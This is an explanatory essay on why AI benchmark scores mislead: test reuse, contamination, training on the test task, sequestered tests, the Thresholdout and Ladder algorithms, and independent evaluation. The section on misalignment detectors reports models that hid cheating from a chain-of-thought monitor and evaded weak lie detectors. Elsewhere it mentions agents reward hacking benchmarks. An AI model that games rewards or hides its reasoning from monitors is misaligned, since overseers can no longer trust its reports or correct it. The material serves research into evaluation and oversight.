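Honest developers don't do this, but *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) notes that it resembles the common practice of combining models selected for their scores. Researchers have designed algorithms that protect a held-out test by limiting the information developers can get from each score.

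### Why the worst case seldom happens

There is good evidence that several benchmarks kept some value after researchers reused them for years, which would not have happened if tests wore out at the worst-case rate. ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, has 50,000 test images and 1,000 possible labels. When Feldman and colleagues deliberately tried to inflate a score on it, with help from a good existing model, 5,000 queries raised the score by only about 3 points. With so many possible labels, each score reveals less about the right ones.

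Another reason, according to Mania and colleagues, is that image models make the same predictions, including the same mistakes, far more often than their accuracy alone would imply. Testing a thousand of them on the same data therefore carries much less risk of misleading scores than testing a thousand unrelated models would. In one calculation for ImageNet, accounting for this similarity roughly quadrupled the number of models researchers could safely test.

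In competitions on the website Kaggle, contestants repeatedly check their progress against one test set, and a second set, used once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the rankings on the two sets in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The best-known check is the new ImageNet test that Koyejo relies on. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones. With that many photographs the margin of error is about one point, so chance can't explain the drop. The researchers had to decide whether years of tuning had fitted the models to the old photographs or the new photographs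 were harder.

The researchers compared many models from different years and found that the later, better models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than the earlier ones. If tuning had caused the drop, the later models should have lost more, since their developers had had longer to adapt to the old test. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. The researchers could also recover almost exactly the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest of their new photographs. They concluded that the drop came from small differences in how people had selected the pictures, and probably not from tuning against the old test.

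This is strong evidence that reuse did little harm to ImageNet's ranking, but it doesn't make the scores trustworthy. Two teams followed the same procedure and produced tests on which a model's scores differ by more than 10 points, and neither score is the model's accuracy on photographs in general. Chance also affects scores more on a smaller test. The invented assistant's test has 500 cases, a hundredth of ImageNet's 50,000, so at the same accuracy its chance errors are ten times as large.

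### Practising for the type of question

The ranking held on ImageNet partly because most of the competing models had learned from the same training pictures. But language model developers choose their own training material, and some choose material that resembles the tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this *training on the test task*. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions before testing it on a multiple-choice benchmark. The model hasn't seen the test's own questions, and the practice breaks no rule.

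Researchers tested 56 models on two benchmarks, MMLU for knowledge and GSM8K for mathematics. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, because developers had begun to describe preparing models for benchmark tasks late that year. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources and about 600,000 mathematics examples. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

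The newer models might instead have memorised the test questions. To check, the researchers used two more benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Testers normally score these by which answer the model rates as most probable, without showing it a list of options. The newer models had no advantage in that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

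This preparation changed the ranking as well as the scores. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 family of models looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia. Afterwards, none of the three families was superior. Koyejo cautioned that a benchmark can fail even as a compass, and this is one such case. People who read a public ranking usually cannot find out whether the models had similar preparation.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became normal for everyone. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly propose giving all models equal practice before a test, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommend making this the default in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Outsiders can give this practice only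 to models that developers allow others to train further. The 56 models are also old and mostly small by today's standards, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over, though developers still have good reason to prepare their models for well-known tests.

Singh and colleagues found a similar effect with data from Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators object that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard itself. The result still shows that a model can improve a great deal on one kind of test while improving little on other tasks.

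A developer of a clinic assistant could do the same by training it on 20,000 other written cases. The assistant would become very good at written cases, including new ones, but might be no better at helping a patient who forgets to mention her stiff neck.

### Test items in the training data

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. A model that has memorised those items will lose its high score on new questions of the same type, unlike a model that has only practised that type of question. A system that a developer has overfitted by adaptive reuse will also do worse on new questions, even if its training data contained no test items, because information about the test came in through the scores.

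Contamination is often accidental because developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and many benchmarks are on the web. Developers can check for it by searching the training data for passages that match the test word for word, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research showing that such a search misses paraphrased test items, and that models can also learn test content from other datasets derived from the benchmark.

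*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks with the same meaning. This can reveal a good deal of overlap between those two sets, but it would not show whether the underlying model had read a test item in an earlier round of training.

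AI agents can also find the answers during the test. The tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified come from problems that programmers have already fixed, and each project's later history contains the fixes. The research group Epoch AI therefore deletes that history and cuts off network access before it runs the benchmark (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

An agent that earns a score without doing the task is *reward hacking*. Koyejo cites audits from 2026 in which agents did this, and in which unintentional mistakes in the tasks changed the rankings. Tuning makes the problem worse because a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version will keep it whether it does the tasks or uses a shortcut. If passing the test also earns a reward in training, the model will learn to use the shortcut more.

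### Goodhart's law

People often call all these problems Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term for cases where optimizing for a measure destroys its statistical relationship to the goal, and distinguishes four ways this happens. The examples in the table are invented.

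| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with the clinic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for luck and other errors in the measure. | The best of 20 equally good versions is only the luckiest. |
| Extremal | The score tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extreme. | Versions that ask more questions give better advice, until one asks 40 and patients give up. |
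| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that doesn't affect the goal. | The developer drills the assistant in the style of the written cases, and its medical knowledge stays the same. |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure. | The network offers a contract for scores above 90, and a supplier obtains the 500 cases and trains on them. |

Selection inflation is the simplest kind of regressional error. A longer test reduces it, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that any imperfect measure inevitably leaves some regressional error. Even with a test of a million written cases, the developer would favour versions that happen to be better at written cases than at helping patients.

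Their example of a causal error closely resembles the MMLU result. Suppose pupils who do well on one test usually do well on another. If a teacher trains them in test-taking, their scores on the two tests may correlate less closely. Training on the test task can be a causal error of this kind. By their definition, contamination is a Goodhart effect when a supplier seeks out the test items to win a contract, but not when it is accidental, because then nobody was optimizing for the score.

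The variants need different responses. Writing more cases reduces the effect of luck on scores, but it doesn't help against a supplier who has obtained the cases. Hiding the cases doesn't help if a high score on them never indicated good care.

### When the leaders are too close to rank

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close together that it can no longer distinguish them. This can happen because the systems have become good at the tasks, without any overfitting. Koyejo cites a 2026 study in which close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separated the leading models.

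Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified task by task in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. The top two entries had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten had all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so they differed on only 164. The researchers also compared neighboring entries in the top 30 and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 29 pairs.

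The top two entries disagreed on only 36 tasks. One would have to win at least 25 of them for a standard test to rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level. That is a lead of 14 tasks, or 2.8 percentage points, while the typical gap between neighbours in the top 30 was one task. When systems fail on the same tasks, selection inflation is smaller, as it was for the 20 versions of the assistant, but the order depends on fewer tasks. With gaps this narrow, luck in a few private tries can determine which system comes first.

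The same method did separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on a larger SWE-bench test, which had 2,294 tasks and systems that varied much more in ability. The entries date from 2023 to 2025, so they don't describe today's best agents. Failing to separate two entries doesn't prove that they are equally good.

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of contamination by checking whether the top ten did better on older tasks, which had had more time to reach the training data. They found no such pattern. This is only weak reassurance, because a task's age would make no difference if the developers' training data covered all 500 tasks equally.

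An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. When several teams entered the same model on the leaderboard with different scaffolds, the best and worst results were typically 15.6 points apart, a wider gap than the 8.8-point range of the whole top 30. Some of the 15.6-point gap may be due to the teams' effort and skill, since nobody assigned the scaffolds at random. Epoch AI saw a similar effect in February 2026, when the same key models scored significantly higher after it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits.

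## Keeping test material out of development

Developers train a system on one set of material, compare versions on a *development set*, and save a *final test set* until the system is finished, so that the final score comes from material they didn't use in development. The developer of the invented clinic assistant could write 1,000 cases, tune on 500 and save the other 500 for the final test.

When the final test set is public, keeping it out of development depends on good faith. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, divides 600 items into 420 for development and 180 "blind" ones. The organisers intend to publish all 600, and teams promise not to look at the blind items while building their systems. That promise may be enough for careful teams, but it won't stop a company from accidentally collecting the items when it gathers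 web pages for training.

Many test authors add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test files and exclude them from training data. The string helps only if developers search for it and people who copy test items elsewhere copy the string too.

### Tests that only a host can read

The host of a *sequestered test* keeps the items private and runs other people's systems on them. *QuArch* (2025), a computer architecture benchmark, has public and hidden questions, and researchers who want a place on its leaderboard must submit their model for scoring on the hidden ones. This stops developers from reading the hidden questions or training on them directly.

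A host with both public and hidden items can also check for memorisation by comparing scores on the two sets. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 hidden ones. Models scored 3.8 points lower on the public items on average, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. *AusClinBench* acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. The public items might be harder, which would hide any benefit from having seen them.

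The comparison is more informative if the two sets match from the start. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of 1,670 questions on Thai law, has a hidden test of 500, with 29 or 30 questions from each of 17 areas of law. Thirteen models ranked in nearly the same order on the hidden test as on the released set. If a later model does much better on the released questions than on the hidden ones, the host has good reason to suspect that its developer trained or tuned it on the released questions.

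Hidden items can still leak during testing. Most leading models run on their makers' servers, so whoever runs the test has to send the questions there. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, keeps its test items unpublished but discloses that every model's provider receives them during evaluation. The answer key can also leak if another company's model does the grading. *QuArch* therefore requires graders that run locally or come from a service that guarantees not to train on what it receives.

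Google DeepMind (2026) describes a "double-blind" arrangement that addresses the first problem. Google's model answers the evaluator's questions inside a protected computing environment. Cryptographic evidence shows that Google cannot see the questions and that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Google may still learn something about the test if it repeatedly receives the model's scores.

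### Fresh items, retired items and records

A host can also replace the items. For *MedPhysBench*, programs generate the questions and answers from a secret key, so a new key can produce another test if the first one leaks. A published *hash*, a short digital fingerprint of the test, lets others check later that nobody has changed the items. Generating questions this way works for calculations, but the clinic assistant's cases need a panel of doctors to agree on each answer. A reserve of unused questions is more practical for tests like that. *NitiBench+* has 672 ready to replace its hidden test.

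New test items can show that a model has memorised the old ones. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a set of new school mathematics problems modelled on the benchmark GSM8K. Some models' accuracy was up to 13 per cent lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. However, new items don't correct for a model's practice on the same type of problem.

Cruz and Aji propose an occasional contest that would combine several of these protections. A small committee would collect tasks, restrict access to them and publish a hash of them. Developers would know the rules and the answer format but not the kinds of task, and each would submit a frozen system before the committee revealed any of the tasks. The organisers would run every entry with the same software, then release the tasks and the scoring code. A team could still build many versions and use its own tests to choose among them, but it couldn't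 use scores on the sealed tasks.

Releasing the tasks also means they can no longer support a claim about unseen material, though they can still help with development. The same applies inside a company whenever an engineer changes the system because of a failure they read on the final test, and the failed item then belongs in the development set.

Records help people decide when test material has influenced development. Cruz and Aji want organisers to log each system's version, settings, failures and use of tools. For the invented assistant, a useful log would also list everyone who opened the final cases, every version scored on them, and what the developer learned each time. A reader who saw from the log that the developer had scored 20 versions would know that the best score needed correcting, although the log wouldn't prevent misuse.

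The contest is only a proposal, and Cruz and Aji concede that its guarantees are weaker for closed models. A company that runs its own model can promise not to change it during the contest, but the organisers have no technical way to ensure that it keeps the promise.

### Limiting what each score reveals

The simplest defence against adaptive reuse is to limit submissions. In the worst case described earlier, the error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so a host can halve the error by allowing a quarter as many.

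Hosts can also give coarser feedback by rounding scores more heavily. When Blum and Hardt (2015) examined the competition website Kaggle in *The Ladder*, it rounded scores to five decimal places. They proved that this was far too fine to stop the contestant who combines random answer sheets by majority vote. This method still works with rounding as coarse as 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points on a test of *n* = 4,000 items.

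#### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets developers consult a held-out set many times. The developer can inspect a training set freely, but only the algorithm can read the held-out set. In each query, the developer requests an average between 0 and 1, such as a version's accuracy. The host chooses a threshold *T*, a noise scale *σ* and a budget *B*. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and usually gives small values.

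1. Draw noise with scale 2*σ* and add it to *T* to get a working threshold.
2. When a query arrives, refuse to answer if the budget is below one. Otherwise, calculate the average on both sets.
3. Draw new noise with scale 4*σ* and add it to the working threshold for this query.
4. If the gap between the two averages is no larger than the result, return the training average and leave the budget alone.
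5. If the gap is larger, return the held-out average plus noise of scale *σ*. Reduce the budget by one and draw a new working threshold as in step 1.

If the threshold is about 4 points and a version scores 70 per cent on the training set and 69 on the held-out set, the developer receives the answer 70 and learns only that the gap is small. If a version scores 85 and 66, the developer receives an answer near 66. This uses one unit of the budget, which shrinks only when the developer discovers that a version has overfitted. The noise keeps any single held-out case from influencing the answers much, an idea from differential privacy.

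Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, where no classifier could do better than 50 per cent. They selected 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables, partly by checking them against a held-out set of 10,000 examples. When they reused that set in the ordinary way to score the finished classifier, the classifier appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, with reported accuracy off by up to 4 points. In another experiment, where 20 of the variables carried real information, it still allowed them to find a good classifier.

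The mathematical guarantee requires much more data. Suppose a developer wants 95 per cent confidence that 100 answers are all within 5 points of the truth, with a budget of ten. The constants in the proof then require about 55 million held-out cases, while writing a fresh test for each of the 100 versions would take about 166,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for practical use and chose looser settings in their experiments, but a host who uses looser settings gives up the formal guarantee.

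#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt made the problem easier by no longer requiring an accurate score for every version. Their algorithm, the Ladder, tracks only the best score so far. They describe it in terms of errors, but it works the same way with correct answers. The host chooses a margin *η*.

1. Start with no best score.
2. Score each new version privately on the held-out set.
3. If there is no best score yet, or the new score beats it by more than *η*, round the new score to the nearest multiple of *η* and make that the best score.
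4. Otherwise, leave the best score unchanged.
5. Publish the best score and wait for the next version.

The table shows an invented run for the clinic assistant, with 500 held-out cases and a margin of 2 percentage points.

| Version | Private score | Score to beat | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4 | none | 60 |
| 2 | 61.8 | 62 | 60 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 62 | 64 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 66 | 64 |
| 5 | 65.8 | 66 | 64 |
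| 6 | 66.6 | 66 | 66 |

After version 4, the developer sees 64 again and can't tell whether the new version was slightly worse or useless. Version 5 was 2.4 points better than version 3, but the displayed score didn't change because the algorithm had rounded version 3's score up. Small differences like these are often luck, and hiding them keeps the developer from building on them. The majority-vote contestant learns very little, because random answer sheets soon stop beating the best one so far.

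Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 raises the upper limit on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter, whereas the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow tenfold. Blum and Hardt also give a version that needs no preset margin. It compares a new entry with the best one item by item and requires a lead of more than one standard error.

A participant with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

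#### Why language model developers seldom use these methods

Both algorithms need a gatekeeper who controls every score. Anyone who downloads a public benchmark can score a model on it as often as they like, so the algorithms could help only on sequestered tests, many of which are small. On a test with 500 cases, a margin wide enough to rule out most lucky results would also hide most of the differences between leading systems.

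Developers would also lose much of what makes a tuning evaluation useful, since they improve a system by reading its failures and can't do that with a single published number. Thresholdout also needs a training set of the same kind as the held-out one. A model trained on much of the web has no obvious equivalent, so somebody would have to assemble one. Neither algorithm helps if the model has already seen the questions in training or practised on similar ones.

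The need may also be smaller than the theory suggests. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed, because there was little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who use a test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one already behave much as they would under the Ladder.

### Detectors of bad behaviour

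AI alignment researchers, who try to make systems pursue what their developers intend, face a similar choice. Suppose they have a *misalignment detector*, a test that flags models with the wrong aims. They can use it in training, by penalising a model whenever it fails the test, or save it to check the finished model.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) uses a simple calculation to argue for saving the detector for validation. In its example, only 10 per cent of training ideas produce an aligned model. The detector passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to a misaligned model that fails is enough to make it pass. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 models trained from randomly chosen ideas.

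| Use of the detector | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking finished models | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| Training signal | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% |

If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another random idea, the 50 per cent follows from Bayes' rule, because prior odds of 10 to 90 multiplied by the detector's odds of 90 to 10 give even odds. The 10 per cent is MacDermott's judgement. He thinks training would probably make the small change that gets the model past the detector and leave the model's aims as they were.

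He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers to translate a phrase and finds a French speaker. Bob puts the phrase on a poster around the corner, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and takes the money.

#### How far the argument goes

MacDermott accepts that the result depends on the numbers. If only 1 per cent of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. He also accepts that developers don't pick ideas at random, so adaptive reuse makes the detector less reliable, but he expects this to do much less damage than training on it directly.

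A commenter objected that the ideas will probably succeed or fail together, since alignment may turn out to be easy or hard in general. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that all the ideas work and a 90 per cent chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. But if one model fails and the next passes, the results cancel out and the chance returns to 10 per cent. After five failures and a pass, the chance is about 1 in 59,000. A developer who keeps trying until something passes should therefore count the failures as evidence too.

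*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, also objects that training on a detector may produce more aligned models, even though it makes the detector less informative. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, then 60 per cent of passing models would be aligned even if every model passed, compared with 50 per cent in MacDermott's example. Checking only at the end is also expensive. With MacDermott's numbers, 18 per cent of models pass, so a developer would need five or six complete training runs on average to get one that passes, and few companies would throw away so many runs. The reply recommends using a good detector on disposable runs to find out which training ideas work. That seems sensible, although the developer would then need another detector for the final model.

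*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post, reviews experiments that support both sides. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In one experiment, OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning on coding tasks. The model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. A critic pointed out that the monitor had no access to the model's actions, which made hiding the easiest solution. In another experiment, the research organisation FAR trained models with lie detectors. With a detector that caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85 per cent of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80 per cent, they mostly became honest and lied less than 25 per cent of the time.

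These researchers could tell honesty from evasion because they had an independent way of recognising lies. A company that had trained against its only detector would see the model pass in both cases. The post therefore recommends dividing detectors between training and evaluation, and choosing ones that tend to fail in different situations. If two detectors miss the same lies, keeping one out of training offers little protection.

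### What AI companies say they hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic described how it tries to maintain this separation for its model Mythos Preview. It treats its audits and its monitoring of training and real use as a final test set and doesn't train on them directly. When they reveal a problem, staff build a small, separate test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a remedy, with training data from a third source. Some information from the audits and monitoring still reaches the developers, because the findings determine which problems they work on.

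A technical error partly broke this separation by letting the code that assigned rewards see the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, where the model learns from rewards. Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected the finished model, but thinks it may have influenced the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

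The error had also affected an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic wrote about that model in February 2026, the company said it did not train models in ways that would directly reward reasoning for looking a certain way. A company can wrongly believe that it has kept something out of training, so technical barriers and access records are worth having even where nobody intends to cheat.

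According to Google's guidance for developers, those building a model run "development evaluations" throughout training, while a separate group runs "assurance evaluations" at major milestones. The separate group strictly controls its datasets and passes only general findings back to the developers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the 2026 documentation for one of its models, reports the same arrangement for specialists who try to provoke bad behaviour by hand. General findings reveal less than individual test items, but after enough rounds developers could still fit the model to the test. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can do little to check them.

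### Mistakes in a secret test

Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Cruz and Aji report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the public benchmark GSM8K, but after researchers corrected mistakes in the benchmark, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. Outsiders could make those corrections because they could read the problems. A doctor who suspects that one of the 112 hidden items in *AusClinBench* has an outdated answer cannot check it.

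*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, publishes its method, its results and ten to twenty unused grammar items per language, but keeps the scored items private. Readers can judge the style and difficulty of the questions, but they can't check the scored items for wrong answers. Cruz and Aji propose releasing the whole test later, which would allow a full check, but buyers may have acted on the scores by then.

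A secret, error-free test can also measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique from June 2026, questions the "very low" verdict in Anthropic's alignment assessment of that model. It argues that some of the behavioural measures may not capture alignment and that the model may have recognised the tests. Keeping the tests out of training doesn't answer either objection. Anthropic acknowledges that simulations never perfectly reproduce real use.

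## Making evaluators independent of developers

When a test is secret, readers have to trust whoever wrote it, ran it and reported the result. If the developer did all three, readers are trusting a company that earns money from good scores. Buyers and governments therefore often ask for a *third-party evaluation*, by a body that neither builds nor sells the system, in addition to the developer's *first-party evaluation*.

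A third party can still depend heavily on the developer. Suppose a university tests the invented clinic assistant, but the developer pays for the work, supplies the questions and can stop publication. This counts as a third-party evaluation, although the developer controls most of it. Asking who holds each of five powers is more useful than asking whether the evaluator is a third party, and contracts and published disclosures can answer most of those questions. The examples in the table are invented.

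| Power | What a reader can check | How the university could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions and methods | Who decided what to test, and who could drop a question | The developer removes feverish children from the study because the assistant does badly with them. |
| Directing the staff | Who supervises the evaluators, and who may employ them next | The lead researcher is applying for a job with the developer. |
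| Paying | Where the money comes from, and who can cut it off | The developer funds the research group and renews the grant each year. |
| Granting access | Who decides which versions and records the evaluators see | The developer supplies a version that patients never use. |
| Publishing | Who can delay, edit or stop the report | The developer has 90 days to object, and the clinics sign the contract on day 60. |

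An evaluator may have only some of these powers. For example, a charity that takes no money from the developer may still need the developer's permission to read every document.

### Older rules in engineering and banking

Software engineers have long divided independence in a similar way. IEEE 1012 is a standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware. Verification checks whether a product meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. The current edition, IEEE (2025), requires the most checking for the most critical systems, which it ranks by *integrity level*.

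Engineers who follow the standard distinguish technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means that people who did not build the software examine it, with their own tools where possible. Managerial independence, as described in Software Testing Genius' *Pros and Cons of deploying an Independent V and V Contractor*, means that a separate organisation decides which parts to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the evaluators' budget, and so cannot end an awkward inquiry by cutting their funding.

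Separate tools matter for AI as well. If the university scores the clinic assistant with the developer's grading program, any mistake in that program will affect both sets of results, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The three categories cover questions, staff and money better than they cover access and publication. This is probably partly because a customer who orders custom software can require access in the contract, while most people who use a commercial AI model must accept the seller's terms.

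US bank regulators cared less about keeping validators outside the company. In 2011 they issued guidance, SR 11-7, on the models banks use for purposes such as setting credit limits. It called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who had no stake in a model but enough standing to get it changed. These people could work for the bank if they had not built the model and did not use it. The guidance also called for *outcomes analysis*, in which validators compare a model's predictions with what later happened. Insurers and other financial companies copied much of the guidance.

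On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new text keeps the principle of independent validation, but it is softer and excludes generative AI and AI agents. According to *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), one of the agencies said that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG (2026) adds that supervisors can still object when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law, and that the agencies plan to ask for information about generative AI and agents.

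Judging by the banking model, a developer's own staff can provide some independence if they report to different managers from the people who build the system. Google's separate assurance group resembles this arrangement. But bank supervisors can enter a bank and inspect its validators' work, while an AI company's customers usually have nobody who can inspect its evaluators' work for them.

### Do outsiders report more than developers?

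Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders publish about AI models. They collected 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 sources that appeared later. They scored these on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

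A report scored 0 on a subject if it contained no evaluation of it, 1 if it mentioned one only vaguely, 2 if it gave concrete results but little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result and put it in context. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64, and third parties scored higher on all seven subjects.

The gap is large, but several features of the study widen it. Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail a report gave, not how good the evaluation was, so a full description of a badly designed test could score 3. They included third-party papers only if the papers had passed peer review, but did not require this of developers' blog posts. Peer reviewers tend to demand the kind of detail that earns a 3.

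How the researchers found the material matters even more. A developer's release report got a 0 for each subject it omitted. But the researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper that ignored bias would not normally have turned up in the search for papers on bias. Omissions therefore lowered the developers' average but mostly left the third-party average unaffected. Also, only 211 of the 248 later sources came from outsiders. Developers produced 17, and in the other 20 a developer reported on its own models and its rivals' models together.

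Even allowing for these objections, the scores still show that developers publish little on these subjects when they release a model. They are much weaker evidence that the typical outside study is better science. Some developers used to publish more. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but only vague mentions for its most recent release in the study, and reporting on environmental impact fell across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. In interviews, one person at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The ten interviews help explain the decline but don't show how common that attitude is.

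Even independent evaluators need developers to disclose some information, which the evaluators can check but cannot supply themselves. Only the developer knows for certain where its training data came from, how much computing power it used, or how many people labelled the data and what they earned. An outsider estimating a model's carbon emissions needs to know where the data centre is, and one interviewee said that some computing providers won't even give the zip code.

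### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI launched it in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2 per cent. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

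In January 2025 Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians, some of whom had not known about OpenAI's role. Its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the partnership until about the time o3 was announced. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had made a verbal promise not to train on them. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he personally believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

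No one has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, but the promise covered only training. Using the problems to choose between versions can also inflate a score, as it did for the clinic assistant. A written agreement could have limited how often OpenAI used the problems and required it to keep a log.

Epoch AI ran its own test of the public release of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10 per cent. The lower score does not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably given its model more computing time, and the two tests used different selections of problems. Nobody outside OpenAI could say how much each difference had contributed to the drop.

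Epoch AI had considerable technical independence because it organised the writing of the problems and could run its own tests. Its independence was weaker in funding, access and publication. If it had announced in November who had paid and who could read the answers, readers could have discounted the December score from the start.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, which compared coding agents' test results with maintainers' decisions, worked much more closely with a developer in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. It interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and the use of AI.

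METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Access to Anthropic let METR learn more than the company had published. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in a private version of the report, which METR could read, Anthropic was less certain and allowed that the overall factor might exceed two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it would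 have been more informative to say "about two".

METR also compared the private evidence with the company's published view of the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but added that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody could have checked either point properly from public documents.

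#### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers speed up their work.

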